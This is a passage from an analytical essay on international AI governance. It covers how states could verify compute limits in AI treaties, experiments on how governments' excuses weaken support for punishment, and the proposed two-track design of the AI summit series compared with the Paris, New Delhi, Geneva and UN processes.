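Military data centres may be easier to check. Both sides could inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container and seal it. The army could then move the container to a secret place while the data centre continued to send proof of compliance. Harack and colleagues call this idea highly speculative, partly because the signals might reveal the container's location.

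### Political choices

How states enforce an agreement affects what they have to check. If chips need a digital licence to run, states can check compliance before the work starts. But a Prover that issues its own licences can leave the agreement and keep using its chips. If the Verifier issues them instead, it can switch off another country's computers, which few governments would accept unless they had the same power in return.

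The location of the chips matters for a similar reason. A government that leaves an agreement can seize the hardware on its own territory but not the hardware abroad. If rivals gradually moved some of their chips to neutral countries, each would lose access to those chips by leaving. The penalty would then be part of the agreement, whereas the FATF depends on banks to impose one. Moving chips abroad would be a large sacrifice, though, for countries that see them as a source of national power.

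States also have to decide how much certainty is enough. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told Congress in 1988 that no treaty could be verified with complete certainty, while defending one that banned a class of nuclear missiles. Harack and colleagues imagine a verification system that works perfectly but covers only 80 percent of a country's AI hardware. They say that how much the other 20 percent should worry rivals depends on the agreement's purpose. If the country had a million advanced chips, 200,000 would be outside the system. The largest models of early 2025 needed only tens of thousands to train, so 200,000 would be far too many for a ban on training such models, but might be acceptable for a rule meant to slow an arms race.

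The report takes no position on whether an international institution should run the checks, but describes one as most useful when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. Checks can be direct, where a foreign state or international body examines the activity itself, or indirect, where it relies on someone else, usually a national regulator. Verifiers (those doing the checking) tend to prefer direct checks because they learn more, while Provers (the states being checked) tend to prefer indirect ones because their secrets stay within the country.

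Indirect checks are closer to the FATF's method, but they are probably weaker for AI, because a regulator's claim about a secret training run is hard to confirm and the regulator may want to protect its country's leading company. An international body could also help if the Prover and the Verifier in the data centre scheme disagree in public, though the report does not develop this use. Only those two necessarily see the results, so other countries will need someone they trust to tell them who is right.

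### Would proof lead to punishment?

Harack and colleagues say little about punishment. Morse has studied it with the political scientist Tyler Pratt, though not for AI. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025), they argue that accused governments try to talk their way out of punishment. A government may deny the facts, as Russia did when it called the evidence of killings in Bucha fake. It may also attack the rule itself, or say that the rule does not apply to its case, as Russia did when it described its invasion of Ukraine as self-defence.

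Morse and Pratt tested these responses on about 2,800 Americans in September 2024. Everyone read two invented stories set five years in the future, one about a country that may have invaded its neighbour and one about a government jailing its opponents. The accused government either declined to comment or gave one of the three responses. In the invasion story, it blamed separatists, called the rules on force obsolete, or said it was defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists. Some participants then read a rebuttal from a UN expert body. All participants rated four possible punishments, including economic sanctions, and Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into one score.

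A government's denial lowered support for punishment by 0.16 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Saying that the rule did not apply lowered it by 0.28 points. Attacking the rule itself had no statistically clear effect. The UN's rebuttal cancelled the effect of denial, but it recovered only about 0.1 of the 0.28 points lost when the government said that the rule did not apply. In UC Santa Barbara's *How information disorder shapes global politics*, Morse said that governments do fairly well when they dispute what a law covers.

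The pattern was similar among 285 officials, mostly from foreign and defence ministries, whom Morse and Pratt recruited on LinkedIn. Claiming an exception seemed to work on officials from richer Western countries and denial on those from the Global South, but the sample was too small to be confident of the difference. Only 2 percent of the people they contacted took part, and more than half of the final sample worked for the US government. The larger weakness is that people face no consequences for supporting punishment in a survey, while sanctions hurt the country that imposes them. The experiments show how excuses change people's willingness to punish, but they don't show what governments do.

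Applying these results to AI is an inference. Suppose a country secretly trains a model larger than a treaty allows and then denies it. Matching strings and a failed test would be strong evidence against the country, provided the public trusts whoever announces the result. In the experiment, the UN cited physical evidence and eyewitnesses, but in an AI case it would have to cite a calculation done in a building that journalists could not enter.

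The country could instead admit the training run and say that the model was for defence against cyberattacks, and that the treaty was never meant to prevent such uses. The data centre scheme could prove how large the run was, but not whether that excuse was reasonable. AI rules may also start with less public support. Morse and Pratt limit their theory to serious violations of old and widely accepted laws, and they expect breaches of newer rules to cause less outrage. Attacking the rule itself did little in their experiments, but it might work better against a treaty that most people had never heard of.

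According to UC Santa Barbara's summary of her article "Information Disorder and Global Politics", Morse argues that many theories of international relations assume a steady supply of reliable information, which no longer exists. Even credible findings now have more trouble getting noticed. The university also reports her view that political elites may be as open to misleading claims as the public. If so, an AI inspectorate that failed to persuade the public could not count on persuading ministers privately.

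Precise rules would leave states less room for excuses. The data centre scheme also requires them, because a computer can only test a rule that has been written as code. This limits Morse's earlier advice that governments can start without agreeing on definitions. They could promise in general terms to prevent dangerous AI, but they could not check that promise automatically until they had agreed on what counts as dangerous.

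## How the AI summits could be organised

Governments need a place to negotiate an AI agreement before anyone can check it. Since 2023 they have met at a series of AI summits, which have no treaty, permanent staff or fixed membership. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more lasting design. Morse is 16th of the memo's 30 authors and one of its secondary co-authors. As with the verification report, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

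Some of the other authors have a stake in the subject. Henry de Zoete led the British government's work on the first summit and co-led its negotiations for the second, and the memo describes both as successes. Two authors work at Google DeepMind, which would probably get a seat in the proposed inner group. Several others work at Chinese research institutes, which is unusual for a policy memo from Oxford.

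### What the first summits produced

Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park in November 2023. They signed the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, defined in the memo as systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day. The summit also led to an international scientific report on the risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made voluntary safety commitments and agreed to present their plans for managing risks at the next summit. Governments also promised to form a network of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

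Velasco and colleagues worried that this would not last. Each host chose its own guests and topics, and later hosts might know less about AI safety than Britain did. Other forums were also competing for ministers' attention.

At the Paris summit, France chose to move away from the safety focus and promoted open innovation, sustainability and inclusion, according to Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, whose author sat on the steering committee. Fifty-eight countries signed the final statement. As Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary*, it contained nothing concrete about AI safety and did not mention the scientific report that came out of Bletchley. Velasco and colleagues had published their memo only a week earlier and already knew of the French plans, so the summit supports their diagnosis but is not much of a test of it. The memo also came too late to change the summit.

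### An inner group for advanced AI

The memo's main proposal is to split each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of countries would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies present. In Track 2, a much wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public, for example by speeding up scientific discovery. Any political declaration would come mainly from Track 1.

Velasco and colleagues also considered a summit about safety alone, but some countries might think it ignored the benefits of AI. A summit about every AI topic could get stuck in older disputes, such as how to regulate social media. If the host picks the guests, the group changes every year and the host may seem to favour its friends. If every country takes part, agreement is harder and the result may be weak. A fixed club can decide faster but looks elitist. Velasco and colleagues hope that two tracks would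 give the speed of a club without excluding everyone else.

Countries would qualify for Track 1 through their AI capabilities, their authority over leading developers, their experts or their AI rules. The provisional list has 15 countries and the EU. All of them attended the Bletchley summit, but 13 other countries that signed its declaration are not on the list, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Switzerland.

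No African or Latin American country is on the list, and Kenya is the only member of the safety institute network left off it. The memo mentions geographical diversity as a possible criterion, but it is not one of the four used to draw up the list. The memo also does not show how those four were applied, and it is not obvious why Spain qualifies and Switzerland does not.

The role of companies is also unclear. The memo gives them observer status in one place but elsewhere describes Track 1 as a decision-making group of countries and companies. If companies are members rather than observers who can advise on rules, they could help block rules that would cost them money.

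So far, no host has adopted the two tracks. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was larger and broader than Bletchley. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website, lists 88 countries that backed the final declaration. Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) reports that 13 AI companies made new non-binding commitments and 22 countries signed a non-binding charter on spreading AI more widely. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the declaration for lacking accountability mechanisms.

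The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), are spreading the benefits of AI and making its use safe and trustworthy. These resemble the subjects of the two tracks, but the Swiss government has not announced a core group to deal with safety separately.

In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up to the memo, with Morse as the fifth of 14 authors. They again call for two tracks, so that growing public engagement does not detract from work on the most advanced AI.

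### Meetings and staff

The first two summits were about six months apart. Velasco and colleagues thought this pace would strain hosts that had no permanent staff, and that summits could become repetitive if governments had no time to carry out their promises. They recommended one summit a year, with a smaller meeting of ministers and technical experts in between. This meeting could review new research and check progress on earlier promises.

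The summits have become less frequent. New Delhi came a year after Paris, and Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi. But the gap before Paris had already grown to almost nine months, so hosts were spacing the summits out independently of the memo. The technical meetings have still not been held, and the follow-up recommends them again. Switzerland plans a series of events before its summit, but these are open consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society.

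The memo also recommends a small secretariat that stays in place between summits and works with staff appointed by the host. The G7 leaves most of this work to each year's host, which is cheap and flexible but can lead to lost knowledge and incomplete records. A fully independent secretariat would provide the most continuity, but it would cost more and require long negotiations. Governments might also distrust the organisation that housed it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already runs the secretariat of another AI partnership, but China is not an OECD member.

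Nobody has created such a team. After the New Delhi summit, Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* still described the series as ad hoc, with no central secretariat. A Swiss ministry is leading preparations for the Geneva summit, and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is coordinating them, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). When the summit ends, these organisers may take much of what they have learned with them.

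Velasco and colleagues also wanted the secretariat to track whether governments and companies keep their promises. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, has now offered to do this. It would therefore be tracking some of its own founders. It also has no power to inspect anyone, so it could only use what companies publish or choose to share.

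### Choosing hosts and topics

Under the memo's plan, hosting would rotate between regions. Core-group countries in the next region would bid, and the core group would choose the host two years ahead. A fixed rotation between countries might select one that was not ready, while open bidding would favour rich countries. Joint hosts could share the costs but might block each other.

This plan fits badly with the membership list. Only core-group countries could host, so no African or Latin American country would ever have a turn unless the list changed. Switzerland could not have hosted either.

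The AI summits have so far alternated between Europe and Asia, with meetings in Britain, South Korea, France and India. Switzerland will host the next one, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028. This pattern began before the memo and covers only two regions, though it resembles regional rotation.

Switzerland did declare its interest two years ahead, in the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), but its president confirmed the plan only in February 2026, and there was no sign of the vote between bids that the memo describes. The UAE has been named host for 2028, so governments at least know the hosts further ahead than before.

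The memo also proposes that the previous, present and next hosts plan together, an arrangement called a troika, and follow a roadmap covering several years. A committee of Track 1 countries would set the agenda for advanced AI, and the host would set the one for Track 2. Hosts would still have the final say over what their summit produces. This could cause trouble if the committee put the testing of AI models on the agenda and the host left it out of the final declaration.

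Something like a troika exists. Switzerland prepared its offer with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and its president said it would work with the UAE. The Emirati state news agency called the UAE co-chair of the Geneva summit, in Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), but the Swiss government did not mention a co-chair when it announced how it would organise the summit. But the follow-up memo finds that each host still drives its own agenda.

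It is hard to credit the memo with any of this. Governments already knew the troika from the G20, and Britain had helped South Korea organise the second summit. The summit organisers probably knew the proposals, since some had attended a workshop for the memo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which published the memo, also ran an official event in New Delhi before the Indian summit. But this contact does not show that the organisers acted on the advice, and the Swiss did not credit the memo in their announcements.

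### The UN's own forum

The memo's last recommendation is regular contact with the United Nations and the network of safety institutes. Before the memo appeared, UN members had already agreed on a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in their 2024 Global Digital Compact. In 2025 they passed a resolution to establish the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, whose members took up their posts in February 2026.

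The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Every UN member can attend. The Dialogue produces a summary and no negotiated rules. According to Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the summary will feed into a review of the Compact, expected between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then start work on a treaty or shut down both the Dialogue and the panel.

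The summits and the UN have begun to coordinate in small ways. A Swiss minister announced the date of the Geneva summit at the Dialogue, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The summit will run alongside AI for Good, a UN conference, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Velasco and colleagues suggested aligning schedules in this way, though it is easy to do when the events share a city.

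They were more cautious about the network of safety institutes. It could give the summits technical knowledge, but China does not belong to it and might stay away if the summits relied on it too much. The plans the Swiss government announced in August 2026 did not give the network a role.

AI therefore already has a regime complex of overlapping institutions. For example, the UN panel and the team behind the report that Bletchley started now both summarise the science. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, thinks governments will have to live with some of this complexity. In his speech *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026), he compares AI to engines, which fall under thousands of separate norms. He notes that rules for planes are more uniform than rules for cars because planes are part of global traffic. By the same reasoning, an AI model used all over the world needs more common rules than a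 program for one country's tax office. That supports the memo's focus on advanced AI but does not settle who should write the rules.

### Who should be in the room?

In Shanghai in 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres rejected the idea of an inner group, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026*. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not control the rules. Switzerland, the next host, is therefore unlikely to champion Track 1.

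Velasco and colleagues reply that a small group is more likely to reach concrete agreements, and that other countries would have Track 2 and already take part in wider AI talks at bodies such as the UN. This is a good reply for promises that only a few countries can keep. If companies in five countries build all the most powerful models, and those five governments agree on how to test them, adding 100 countries without such companies will not make the tests better.

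The reply is much weaker when governments have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the weapon could kill people in countries with no AI industry. Those countries would be in Track 2, discussing the benefits of AI, while Track 1 decided how safe the model had to be. The links to the UN would not give them a vote either, since the memo describes those links as aligned schedules and shared information.

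Rules made by a small group can also spread far beyond its members, as the FATF's did. Countries in Track 2 could elect a few members of Track 1 from regions without leading developers. This would slow the talks a little but give countries outside the group someone to speak for them. Trager and colleagues proposed board seats of this kind for their AI organisation.

### When states take an issue elsewhere

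If excluded countries cannot change the summits, they may turn to other institutions. In *Contested multilateralism* (2014), Morse and Keohane study how states use one international institution to challenge another. Dissatisfied states may move an issue to an existing body whose rules they prefer ("regime shifting") or create a rival body ("competitive regime creation"). Either counts as contested multilateralism only if the second body's rules or practices conflict with those of the first or significantly change them, so a dispute within a single institution does not qualify.

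One of their examples is NATO's use of force against Serbia over Kosovo. NATO members had no Security Council resolution, but they acted through NATO, another international institution, rather than individually. This challenged the Council's monopoly on approving the use of force and set a precedent for bypassing it.

Morse and Keohane argue that such a challenge begins when a dissatisfied group fails to change an institution from within. The group then needs an alternative, which is easier to find if it includes powerful states. Normally the institution will adapt to avoid losing authority to a rival. But if it does not believe the group's threat, or if a powerful member blocks the change, the group may turn to the alternative.

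Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, describes a similar case in taxation. Many countries think the OECD's rules divide taxing rights unfairly and are now pursuing a tax convention at the UN. Oweke thinks many countries want AI governance at the UN for a related reason, to avoid depending later on rules they did not help write.

Applying Morse and Keohane's idea to the AI summits is an inference, and so far the idea fits them only loosely. Most countries can attend both the summits and the UN Dialogue, and neither has binding rules that could conflict. A Chinese plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization could create a real rival if the new body wrote different standards. But the head of China's delegation did not mention the plan in his remarks in New Delhi, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

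The theory points to a risk in the two-track design. Until now, a country that wanted a different agenda could host a summit and change it, as France and India did. A Track 1 committee would take away hosts' power to change the agenda on advanced AI, and most countries would have no seat on the committee. Those countries would have little chance of changing the summits from within, but they could turn to the UN Dialogue, which had not yet met when the memo came out. The two tracks might therefore produce faster agreement on safety among fewer countries, while the others worked on different rules at the UN.

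Keeping the summits open carries the opposite risk. If they become too broad to discuss safety in detail, the countries with the leading AI companies are powerful enough to move that discussion to the G7 or another small club without anyone's permission.

A split might not be permanent. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that setting up or moving to another institution is costly, so doing it shows that dissatisfied states are serious. In the long run, this can lead the rival institutions to accommodate each other and increase cooperation. An inner group on AI might likewise admit more members once it saw others investing in the UN. But this could take years, during which companies would keep releasing new models under whatever rules their governments had set.
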